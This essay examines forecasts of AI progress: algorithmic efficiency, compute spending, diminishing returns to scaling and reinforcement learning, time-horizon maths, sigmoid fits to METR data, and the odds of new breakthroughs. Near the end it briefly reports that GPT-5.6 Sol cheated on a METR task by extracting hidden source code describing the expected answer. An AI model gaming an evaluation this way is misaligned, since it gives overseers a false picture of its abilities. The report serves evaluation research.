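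These figures differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest covers only pretraining, while Scher's also includes later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning. Scher also measures how fast developers catch up to a level of capability that another developer has already reached. Catching up is easier than leading because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capability with about 3% of its training compute. Such savings help developers who are catching up, but they don't measure how quickly the best models will improve.

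The data are also thin. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher drew a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. Many of these lines rest on fewer than seven models, and the yearly gains range from about 2 times at one level to about 30,000 times at another. Scher expected a gain of 20 times in the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 paper, gives a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho adds that these numbers might change from one day to the next.

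Experiments have found smaller gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual improvements behind the 2024 paper's total gain of 22,000-fold over eleven years. They removed modern features from a small transformer (the design behind today's language models) and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. All the changes they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, together gave only a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold.

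Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at larger scales. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as both used more compute, and extrapolating that trend to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and data, as in Chinchilla, multiplies this by 3.7, and the other changes multiply it by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. These numbers are rough because the LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP, while the estimate is for runs that used more than $10^{22}$.

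If this is right, better methods and more compute aren't separate inputs. Part of the seemingly steady progress in methods comes from one or two old inventions that become more useful as training runs grow, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, divided the gains differently. They combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public training data from the same years, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data gave a 12-fold gain over the period, and better designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a gain of about 15-fold, or 1.57 times a year, which is less than the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two. Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to show gains that depend on scale, and that careful filtering of data may matter less for large models. Much of the improvement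 in data came from better selection among the same web pages, and the gains from that are limited.

How much of the progress came from compute and how much from better methods is uncertain. The slope from Ho and colleagues implies that fivefold annual growth in compute adds about 0.27 to the capability score each year, and they estimate that better methods add about 0.30. The total of 0.57 is close to the 0.55 they measured, but this doesn't confirm the split, because they calculate the contribution of methods as whatever compute leaves unexplained. Their slope also ranges from 0.12 to 0.20 across three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, which puts compute's share anywhere from about a third to nearly three-fifths. Anson Ho also points out that capabilities had kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which counts against giving compute most of the credit.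 He thinks better data explains the improvement more easily than scale does.

### What the spending shows

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, and as of their first-quarter 2026 results, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

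Heavy spending on AI shows that investors expect results, and people often treat it as evidence of future progress because companies are unlikely to spend so much without good reason. But many investors base their expectations on the same public charts as everyone else, so counting both the charts and the investors' confidence partly counts the same evidence twice. AI companies also have private test results, so their own spending decisions are somewhat stronger evidence.

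The money is more important as a cause. It buys chips, data and researchers' time, and experiments have measured how more compute and data affect a model's loss. That effect doesn't depend on whether the investors profit. Many of the telecoms companies that laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s went bankrupt, but their cable still worked.

Spending can also fail to produce the results a company wants. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a spring post on the Second Thoughts blog, lists five companies that had been able to spend billions of dollars on frontier models and describes three of them (Google, Meta and xAI) as not getting success for their money. This is one writer's opinion, and it mostly concerns whether these companies could keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, not whether their models were improving. It is a warning to anyone who invests in a single company,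 but the field as a whole needs only one or two companies to spend their money well in order to progress.

An investment boom that brings in too little revenue will eventually end, however well the models work. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, estimates that on current trends, each computing cluster for training frontier models would cost over $100 billion by 2030. It argues that AI companies could justify this spending if their revenue kept growing at its current rate. Revenue growth is a sensible test of whether investment can continue, but relying on it makes the forecast for compute depend on extending another trend.

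### When the inputs are themselves uncertain

Forecasting capability from its inputs improves on extending the capability trend only if the forecaster can predict the inputs without just extending their past growth. Anthropic's spending on compute, for example, has grown about fourfold a year. Three more years at that rate would take it from nearly $40 billion to about $2.5 trillion a year, more than twice the whole industry's current capital spending.

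Past growth also used up one-time advantages. The Second Thoughts post reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Before then, chipmakers were producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could quickly switch their factories to AI chips.

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the computing power for 2028 is already under construction. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, while the largest data centre it knew of in November 2026 had 1.5 million. The causal forecast for the next two years therefore rests partly on construction that forecasters can observe. After that, it depends much more on what companies will be willing and able to pay.

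A new method can make a causal forecast wrong, just as it can a simple trend extrapolation. Ho and colleagues found that a trend line drawn in September 2024, as reasoning models were arriving, would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress.

Even so, a causal model can show what would happen if one of the inputs slowed down, which a trend line can't. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, but the computing power of new AI chips has recently grown only 2.5-fold a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate and methods kept improving as before, the figures from Ho and colleagues imply that capability would rise by about 0.45 a year instead of 0.57. If the gains from better methods also shrank in proportion, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest they might, the rise would be about 0.32. Another step as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would then take 2.3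 years in the first case and 3.3 in the second, compared with a little under two at the current pace.

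## The view that each further gain costs more

AI has improved at its recent pace while training compute has grown fivefold a year. Some people accept that more compute makes better models but think the industry has to multiply its spending for each improvement. They expect the improvements to get smaller once it can no longer do that.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, starts from the charts that AI companies publish. OpenAI's chart for o1 shows accuracy on hard mathematics problems rising in a straight line. This looks like steady progress because the horizontal axis is logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the compute by the same factor. The moves from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute. Ord argues that in other areas of life, people would take the need for such increases as proof that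 an approach wasn't scaling.

### What it costs to halve the error

Ord draws on OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws, in which loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Halving the loss therefore takes $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as much compute. Ord told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that developers had already achieved one such halving. A second would take another millionfold increase, and he thought a third was probably out of reach.

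The 2020 formula does imply that halving the loss takes a million times more compute, but it sets no floor on the loss. The scaling law from Hoffmann and colleagues includes a floor, the term $E$, and Chinchilla was already so close to it that no amount of compute could halve its loss. The reducible loss, the part above the floor, is a better measure of what a model still has to learn.

When a developer balances model size and data in the best way, the two terms above the floor stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows. Both therefore shrink as the same power of compute $C$:

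$$L - E \;\propto\; C^{-ab/(a+b)}$$

The exponent $ab/(a+b)$ is about 0.155 with the original 2022 values and 0.178 with the 2024 ones. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by 30% or 34%, respectively. Halving that loss takes about 90 or 50 times the compute, which is a large increase but far less than a millionfold.

| Growth in training compute | Yearly fall in reducible loss, 2022 values | Yearly fall, 2024 values | Years to halve it |
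|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 30% | 34% | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Fivefold a year | 22% | 25% | 2.4 to 2.8 |
| 2.5-fold a year | 13% | 15% | 4.2 to 4.9 |
| Twofold a year | 10% | 12% | 5.6 to 6.5 |
| None | 0% | 0% | never |

A developer who has spent $100 million on compute must spend another $900 million for the next 30% cut, and $9 billion more for the one after that. But each row of the table holds as long as compute keeps growing at that row's rate, however large training runs become, so diminishing returns to compute slow progress only when compute grows more slowly.

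Ord agrees with this. In his essay, he describes AI progress as impressive for the time it took but unimpressive for the resources it used. He thinks the early believers in scaling were right that costs could grow a lot, but he worries that they can't keep growing forever.

Diminishing returns can also slow spending, since investors may stop paying if the next model disappoints. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, and the company soon withdrew it. Forecasters who multiply growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency usually treat the two as independent, but investment would probably suffer too in a bad year for new methods.

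Ord thinks better methods do little to change this pattern. In his view, they reduce the compute needed for every level of quality by some factor, but each level still takes the same multiple of the compute needed for the last. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues are evidence against this, at least for the largest improvement they studied. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grew with compute, so the switch lowered the multiple itself. The multiple therefore isn't fixed, though nobody knows whether another invention will lower it again.

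### A projection that results had already overtaken

Using a scaling curve to estimate the cost of future gains can go wrong, as an earlier estimate shows. In *Scaling AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2023) used OpenAI's published data on how often models of different sizes wrote working programs. Lohn converted compute into dollars by assuming that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train.

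On the resulting curve, a $10 million model solves a problem about 64% of the time and a $100 million model about 74%. A billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%, and a trillion-dollar model about 91%. But when the report came out, an adapted version of GPT-4 already held the record on the same problems, at 94.4%.

The curve predicts only how often a single program from a larger model would work if nothing else changed. A simple change in how people use a model can matter more than its size. Suppose a model solves 74% of problems on each attempt, its attempts are independent, and a reliable test can pick out a correct program. At least one of two attempts would then succeed 93% of the time, at twice the running cost and no extra training cost. Real failures cluster on the harder problems, so the true gain would be smaller, but a developer still might not need the trillion-dollar model.

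A dollar also buys more each year. Going from $100 million to $1 trillion is a 10,000-fold increase. If each year spending on training grows 3.5-fold, chips deliver 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, and better methods triple what that computation achieves, the combined gain is about 16-fold a year. At that rate, the industry would get the equivalent of the 10,000-fold increase in a little over three years. This calculation leaves out reasoning models, which developers train on this kind of problem.

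Lohn saw part of this at the time, and wrote that researchers' ingenuity could do more than large investments. The report was less accurate about demand. It took the lengthening gaps between GPT models, and the popularity of small models on a public download site, as early signs that diminishing returns were weakening the drive for larger ones. But Grok 4, released a little over two years after GPT-4, used an estimated 25 times or so as much training compute, so companies evidently thought the next gain was worth a much higher price.

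### The cost of reinforcement learning

Reasoning models overtook forecasts of this kind, but Ord argues that they need even steeper increases in compute for each further gain. His November 2025 essay, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compares two charts from the launch of o1 that show its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% when OpenAI gave the model 100 times as much compute to answer with, but only from about 33% to 66% when it used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

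The second line is half as steep on a logarithmic axis, so reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. Raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o1 and its successor o3 fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

Ord then converts this into jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Two earlier studies suggest that a similar boost would take about 1,000 times more compute at the answering stage, which implies roughly a million times more compute for reinforcement learning. Ord calls this an educated guess, and one of the two studies was about programs that play board games.

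The early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap because developers started with very little of it. If reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of training a model, using ten times as much adds only 10%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord concludes that further gains will have to come mostly from letting models work longer on each answer, which companies must pay for every time a model is used.

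Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), calls the framing useful but notes that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast. An ability that is too expensive to sell this year may be cheap in two years, so high running costs needn't last. The reply also rightly calls the data on reinforcement learning thin. Ord's slope comes from one company's models and mostly from one mathematics contest, and OpenAI had removed the absolute amounts of compute from its original charts. But falling costs don't remove the burden for the newest models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

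Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), another of Ord's essays, gives a further reason to expect poor returns from reinforcement learning, which is that the model gets little information from each attempt. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. A token chosen from about 100,000 possibilities carries at most 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model can already guess most of it. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check, the model produces a whole solution and gets at most one bit for it. It gets less if the result is easy to predict. For example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time gets about 0.29 bits per attempt on average.

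At the time of o1, a solution took more than 10,000 tokens, and Ord guesses that tasks at the edge of METR's range needed about a million. He estimates the loss of information per unit of training at between 1,000-fold and 1,000,000-fold.

These numbers are upper limits on how much a model could learn, but they don't measure how useful that learning is. Most of the bits in web text concern details such as the exact wording of a comment, whereas the single bit from a passed test bears directly on the skill the developer wants. Scores that give partial credit would also carry more than one bit. Ord acknowledges both points. He suspects that the real drawback is a loss of breadth, with models improving much more at the tasks in their training than at everything else.

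Ord makes a fairly mild forecast in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a forum discussion from February 2026. He expects the contribution of scaling to AI progress to fall by about half. He thinks reinforcement learning could still grow by a factor of 10, and then perhaps by another 10, so he expects an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onwards rather than in 2026. The rapid gains of 2026 therefore don't refute him. He also allows that a new form of scaling may arrive in time, and that METR's time horizons may keep rising because the measure takes little account of cost. This means the forecast is hard to test with time horizons alone, since a continued rise would count against it only if the cost of running the models stayed under control.

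### When ideas get harder to find

New methods have repeatedly rescued AI from the limits of old ones, which raises the question of whether methods also get more expensive to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, studied this across the US economy. They define research productivity as

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

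The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker. If the same number of researchers could keep a technology growing at the same percentage rate indefinitely, research productivity would be constant.

The research productivity behind Moore's law has fallen steeply. The number of transistors on a chip grew steadily from 1971 to 2014, by about 35% a year, while research effort rose 18-fold. Each researcher in 2014 therefore contributed one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971. Counting only the research most relevant to chip density gives a factor of 8 instead of 18, and a broader count gives 26.

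The whole economy shows the same pattern. Since the 1930s research effort has risen 23-fold, while growth in productivity (the part of output growth that doesn't come from more workers or equipment) has fallen by a little less than half, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or about 5% a year. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell for crop yields and medical treatments, and in more than 85% of the firms they examined. The blog Nintil mentions a later study that found the same pattern outside the United States.

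People cite this work on both sides of the argument about AI. Moore's law lasted for decades although each doubling took more research than the one before, so rising difficulty alone doesn't end a trend. But it lasted because the industry could afford the extra research, which grew 18-fold over 43 years, or about 7% a year. The cost of training frontier models has grown 3.5-fold a year, which amounts to an 18-fold rise in less than two and a half years. The comparison is rough because training costs aren't the same as research effort, but AI is clearly using up its room to increase spending much faster than the chip industry did.

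Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in the title of Bloom and colleagues' paper. By the *Must-Read*'s count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as much density as the first one did. On that view, it isn't surprising that the next doubling takes more researchers. Bloom and colleagues more or less concede this, writing that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

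The same ambiguity affects AI. On the ECI, each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly the same number of points, which looks like steeply diminishing returns. But the 50% time horizon has doubled about every six months since GPT-2, and compute growing fivefold a year doubles in a little over five months. By that measure, capability has grown almost in proportion to compute, though better methods also helped a great deal. Whether returns have diminished depends on which scale better reflects what people want from AI.

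### Small gains in accuracy

The main reply to the diminishing-returns argument is that the length of the tasks a model can finish is closer to what people want than its accuracy on short questions. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability $p$, its errors are independent, and one error ruins the task, then it completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to one half gives the longest task that it has an even chance of finishing:

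$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Success per step | Longest task at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps |
| 99.5% | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps |

A model whose accuracy on each step rises from 99% to 99.9% can finish tasks ten times as long. The same gain adds less than one point to its score on a benchmark of single steps, so many people would read it as a sign that progress had stalled.

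Returns still diminish, however. When accuracy is high, $H$ is close to $0.69/(1-p)$, so doubling the length of the task requires halving the errors per step. If errors per step fell only as fast as the reducible loss, each doubling would take 50 to 90 times the compute, or more than two years at the current rate of growth in compute. Time horizons have doubled about five times as fast. Either better methods must account for much of the gain, or errors on the steps that matter must fall much faster than the loss does.

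Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the idea with a task made up of almost trivial steps. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't have to plan or remember any facts, so its failures were errors in carrying out the steps.

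All but the two smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. But after 15 turns, even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes. At a constant 99% accuracy, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%, so the model's accuracy must have dropped along the way. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of size didn't seem to shrink, although the experiment included only three or four sizes from each model family.

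To find out why accuracy dropped, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect on turn 100 when the record was clean, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

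In a final experiment, the models had to add up many numbers in a single response. Without intermediate steps, even models with hundreds of billions of parameters couldn't reliably add more than six. GPT-5, which reasons before it answers, added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This supports the claim that models with similar scores on short tasks can differ greatly on long ones. However, adding numbers from a list is much simpler than real work, and much of the improvement came from extra computing at the answering stage. Ord worries about the cost of that computing.

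The formula assumes that errors are independent, so it can overestimate or underestimate how long a model will work before failing. A model fails sooner than predicted when one mistake leads to more, as in the running-total experiment. It can keep going for longer when it can find and fix its mistakes, as programmers do when a test fails.

Tasks also differ in ways that a single value of $p$ can't describe. On about two-thirds of METR's roughly two-hour tasks, GPT-5 either succeeded every time or failed every time. If it had an even chance of success on every task, six attempts would have given identical results on only about 3% of them. Many failures seem to come from something specific that the model can't do, and greater reliability on the other steps doesn't fix those failures.

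Ord had earlier proposed that AI agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human. In the discussion with Tremlett and Ord's readers, he accepts a later analysis by Gus Hamilton suggesting that the rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton's model and METR's give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task AI can complete with 99% reliability. Many practical uses need such high reliability, so the benefit of a small gain in accuracy is much less certain than the table suggests.

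Longer tasks must also be worth their cost. Ben West, another participant in the discussion, points out that if AI work is worth what a person would earn for it, a task twice as long is worth only twice as much. OpenAI has published charts showing its compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year, which would suggest that value is keeping up with cost. Ord doubts that the compute caused the revenue, and thinks it more likely that growing revenue let the company buy more compute. He also found only weak evidence, in METR's limited data, that the cost of running agents is rising faster than the length of the tasks they complete. If tasks twice as long earn twice as much but cost three times as much, developers can keep moving to longer tasks only while they have profits or investors' money to cover the difference.

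## The view that progress depends on new breakthroughs

Rising costs matter less if researchers find a cheaper way to make the next gain, as they did when they invented the transformer and again when they trained models to reason. Some people think the whole trend depends on inventions like these. On their view, the smooth line on the charts combines a series of separate advances. Each one brings rapid gains that later shrink, and the line keeps rising only because another advance has so far arrived before the previous one's gains ran out.

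*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each generation improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. Ramjets reached theirs at about 3,500 km/h, and the record still stands because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

### Why some researchers expect today's methods to run out

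Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has said "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains his reasons. LeCun thinks a system should compress what it observes into a summary of the important features and predict how that summary will change, instead of predicting raw data such as tokens. In a video of a street, for example, nobody could predict the movement of every leaf, but the path of a car is fairly predictable. A system with such a "world model" could try out an action in simulation before taking it, and so learn from far less experience.

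LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), has had some success. A robot running one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, moved objects it had never seen. But so far, planning with world models works only for fairly short and specific tasks.

The argument centres on the need for AI to learn from less experience. A writer for Transformer had to complete 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence in Florida, while the AI in Waymo's self-driving cars has driven more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has driven over 130,000 times as far.

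This comparison leaves out the many years the human had already spent learning to see and move. Waymo's system also isn't a language model, so the problem isn't specific to the technology LeCun wants to replace. Slow learning matters most where experience is scarce or expensive. Mathematics, by contrast, has plenty of problems whose answers a computer can check, and language models have advanced very far in it without LeCun's kind of world model. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

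Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who helped create AlexNet, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", because training runs are already so large that making them larger is no longer enough. He has also argued that models are much worse than people at applying what they have learned to unfamiliar situations.

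Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks are unreliable in unfamiliar cases and that the field needs new architectures (basic designs for a model). In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he cites a remark by OpenAI's chief executive as support. Altman said he would bet that there is another architecture to find that would improve on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the older LSTM. But someone can expect a better design and still think the present one has years of gains left, so this isn't much of a concession. Marcus also mentions a delay to a Meta model and Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI was "not built right", but these are weak evidence about scaling.

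LeCun, Sutskever and Marcus all doubt that scaling language models will lead to human-level AI. They could be right even if AI soon makes another gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Transformer is sympathetic to the search for alternatives but finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

### A model with two S-curves

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, turned the breakthrough view into a formula and fitted it to METR's data. They used 15 models that METR had labelled as the best of their time, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025).

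They began with a single sigmoid:

$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2)$$

Here $h$ is a model's 50% time horizon, $d$ is its release date, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. The ceiling is $\gamma$, while $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ set the steepness and timing of the rise. The fit put the inflection point, where the curve stops steepening, at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared. METR had reported that its own sigmoid fit put the inflection point far in the future.

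A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. Two months after the fitted curve's inflection point, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 137 minutes on the task suite METR then used, so the curve's ceiling can't have been much above twice that, or about four and a half hours.

The second formula separates what a model gains from ordinary training from what it gains by learning to reason:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

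Both $b$, the base ability, and $r$, the reasoning ability, are sigmoids, and $r$ is zero for a model without reasoning. Because the formula multiplies the two parts, reasoning adds more minutes to a strong base model than to a weak one. The estimated inflection point for base ability was 21 November 2024, about two months after the first reasoning model. For reasoning ability it was 6 June 2026, four months after the estimate was made.

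Ge and colleagues think base ability began to level off when further scaling became too expensive, and that reasoning then kept overall ability rising. However, Zvi notes that OpenAI has since published a record of continued improvement in its pretraining loss. Ge and colleagues' forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then flattens unless there is another breakthrough.

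### What their theorem proves

Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about longer chains of advances. It treats each of $k$ advances as a sigmoid, spaces their inflection points evenly at a distance $\alpha$ of at least 2, and multiplies them:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \sigma(x - i\alpha)$$

Well before the first inflection point, $f$ grows exponentially, in proportion to $e^{kx}$. Between the first and the last it follows roughly

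$$f(x) \approx \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\Big(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\Big)^2\Big)$$

which keeps rising, but at a falling percentage rate. After the last inflection point, $f$ is always between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself, so it has almost nowhere left to go.

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. A sigmoid grows at a rate of about 1 when it is far below its inflection point and hardly grows when it is far above it. If each advance follows a sigmoid, the growth rate of their product is therefore roughly the number of advances that haven't levelled off yet. With four advances, a time horizon that at first doubled every 6 months would later double every 8 months, then every 12, then every 24, and then stop growing.

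Such a chain would slow noticeably long before it ended. Instead, METR's time horizons have grown faster since 2024, and Epoch AI found a speed-up on three of the four measures it compared. The theorem can't account for a speed-up, because the growth rate of a product of sigmoids only falls.

In the fitted two-part formula, the "1 +" in front of the reasoning term means that reasoning contributes nothing before its invention and then raises the growth rate. In the theorem, every advance contributes from the beginning, even years before its invention. The fitted formula is the more believable picture of how breakthroughs work, but the theorem doesn't describe it. If new advances like reasoning kept arriving, growth could continue at a steady rate for as long as they did.

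### How good the fit is

The single sigmoid is fitted by minimising the squared error in minutes, so the newest models almost entirely determine the fit. If a curve is wrong by a factor of ten about GPT-2's two-second time horizon and by 10% about GPT-5's 137 minutes, the GPT-5 error adds about 2,000 times as much to the total. METR fits the logarithm of the time horizon instead, which makes the GPT-2 error count almost 600 times as much as the GPT-5 error.

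A logarithmic scale suits these data better because the margin of error grows with the measurement. METR (2026) describes its usual margin as about a factor of two in each direction, which means a few minutes for GPT-4 but an hour or more for GPT-5. Ge and colleagues' sigmoid typically misses the measurements by about 5 minutes. A curve that passes so close to such uncertain points must be fitting some of the noise.

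The apparent bend is also based on few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 of METR's tasks had estimated lengths between one and four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. A handful of tasks could determine whether the curve seems to flatten or continue as an exponential.

Ge and colleagues give some weight to their finding that two sigmoids fit better than two exponentials in the same formula. The typical errors were about 14 minutes for the two sigmoids, 54 for the two exponentials, and 18 for METR's single exponential. But the two-exponential version becomes a single exponential when $\gamma_2$ is zero, so it could have matched METR's curve. It did worse because the program fitted it to the results of individual tasks, while the comparison used time horizons. The errors are therefore weak evidence about which shape is right.

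Ge and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, call their comparisons unfair, and say that the multiplication needs much more testing. They present their work as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast and consider continued exponential growth plausible too. *Position*, a later version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, still says that it does not offer a rigorous forecast, but its full title states flatly that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially.

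### What happened to the forecast

The 15 models in the paper don't include Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had already added to its chart in December 2025 with a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. METR's interval for the model ran from under two hours to more than twenty, so this measurement alone doesn't refute the sigmoid, but including it would very probably have moved the inflection point to a later date.

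METR added Claude Opus 4.6 eleven days after the paper's date, with a time horizon of about 12 hours. By then METR had changed its task suite, which raised GPT-5's time horizon from 137 to 214 minutes. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same proportion gives about seven hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is well above that, although the bottom of its wide interval is not. Claude Mythos Preview, added in the spring, had a time horizon of 16 hours or more, over twice the adjusted ceiling, so the single sigmoid's forecast was almost certainly wrong.

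People who extended the trend were also too cautious. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

The two-part formula is harder to judge. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, a doubling every seven months gives about ten and a half hours in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently passed that in February, so both METR's original trend and the two-part formula were probably too low. After July, each part of the formula could at most double, so the total could at most quadruple. The formula's ceiling is therefore below about 42 hours, and probably well below, since base ability had already been levelling off for over a year and a half by July.

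No direct measurement settles whether models have passed that ceiling. Naam reports an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's capability index and didn't test models on such tasks. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. On one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In November, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Their conclusion is evidence against a plateau that was supposed to begin in July, but it doesn't rule out a more gradual slowdown.

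The single sigmoid belongs on Alexander's list of failed forecasts, but its failure does little to weaken the argument about breakthroughs. Ge and colleagues, who never claimed that breakthroughs would stop, wrote that the forecast depends on whether to expect another one as large as reasoning, and they left that question to others.

### The chance of another breakthrough

Nobody can say in advance what the next breakthrough will be, but past ones give a rough idea of how often they come. A reasonable list since 2012 has four entries:

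- **2012:** AlexNet showed what large neural networks could do when trained on graphics chips.
- **2017:** Researchers at Google introduced the transformer.
- **2020:** GPT-3 showed how much a language model could gain from pretraining on a much larger scale.
- **2024:** OpenAI's o1 showed the value of training a model to reason.

The following calculation is only an illustration. Four breakthroughs in twelve years is a rate $r$ of one every three years. If they arrive independently of each other at a constant average rate, the chance of none in the next $t$ years is

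$$P(\text{none}) = e^{-rt}$$

For three years this is $e^{-1}$, or 37%.

Four events give only a rough estimate of the rate. One way to allow for this is to treat every possible rate as equally plausible beforehand, as in the derivation of Lindy's law. The chance of no breakthroughs in three years is then $(12/15)^5$, or 33%, so uncertainty about the rate makes little difference here. The result depends much more on what counts as a breakthrough.

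| What counts as a breakthrough | Number in twelve years | Chance of none in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Only AlexNet and the transformer | 2 | 61% |
| The four on the list | 4 | 37% |
| The four, plus AlphaGo's self-play, training on human preferences, Chinchilla's balance of size and data, and tool-using agents | 8 | 14% |

The estimate also depends on the dates chosen. The twelve-year period begins with a breakthrough, which raises the rate slightly. If the count starts just after AlexNet, there are three breakthroughs in twelve years and a 47% chance of none in the next three years. If it includes all the years from 2012 to 2026, with no breakthrough since o1, that chance is 45%.

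But a breakthrough from 2025 or 2026 might not be recognisable yet. Google's researchers presented the transformer mainly as a better way to translate text. The breakthrough in reasoning is also hard to date, because researchers were already prompting models to work step by step in 2022, two years before OpenAI released a model trained to do it.

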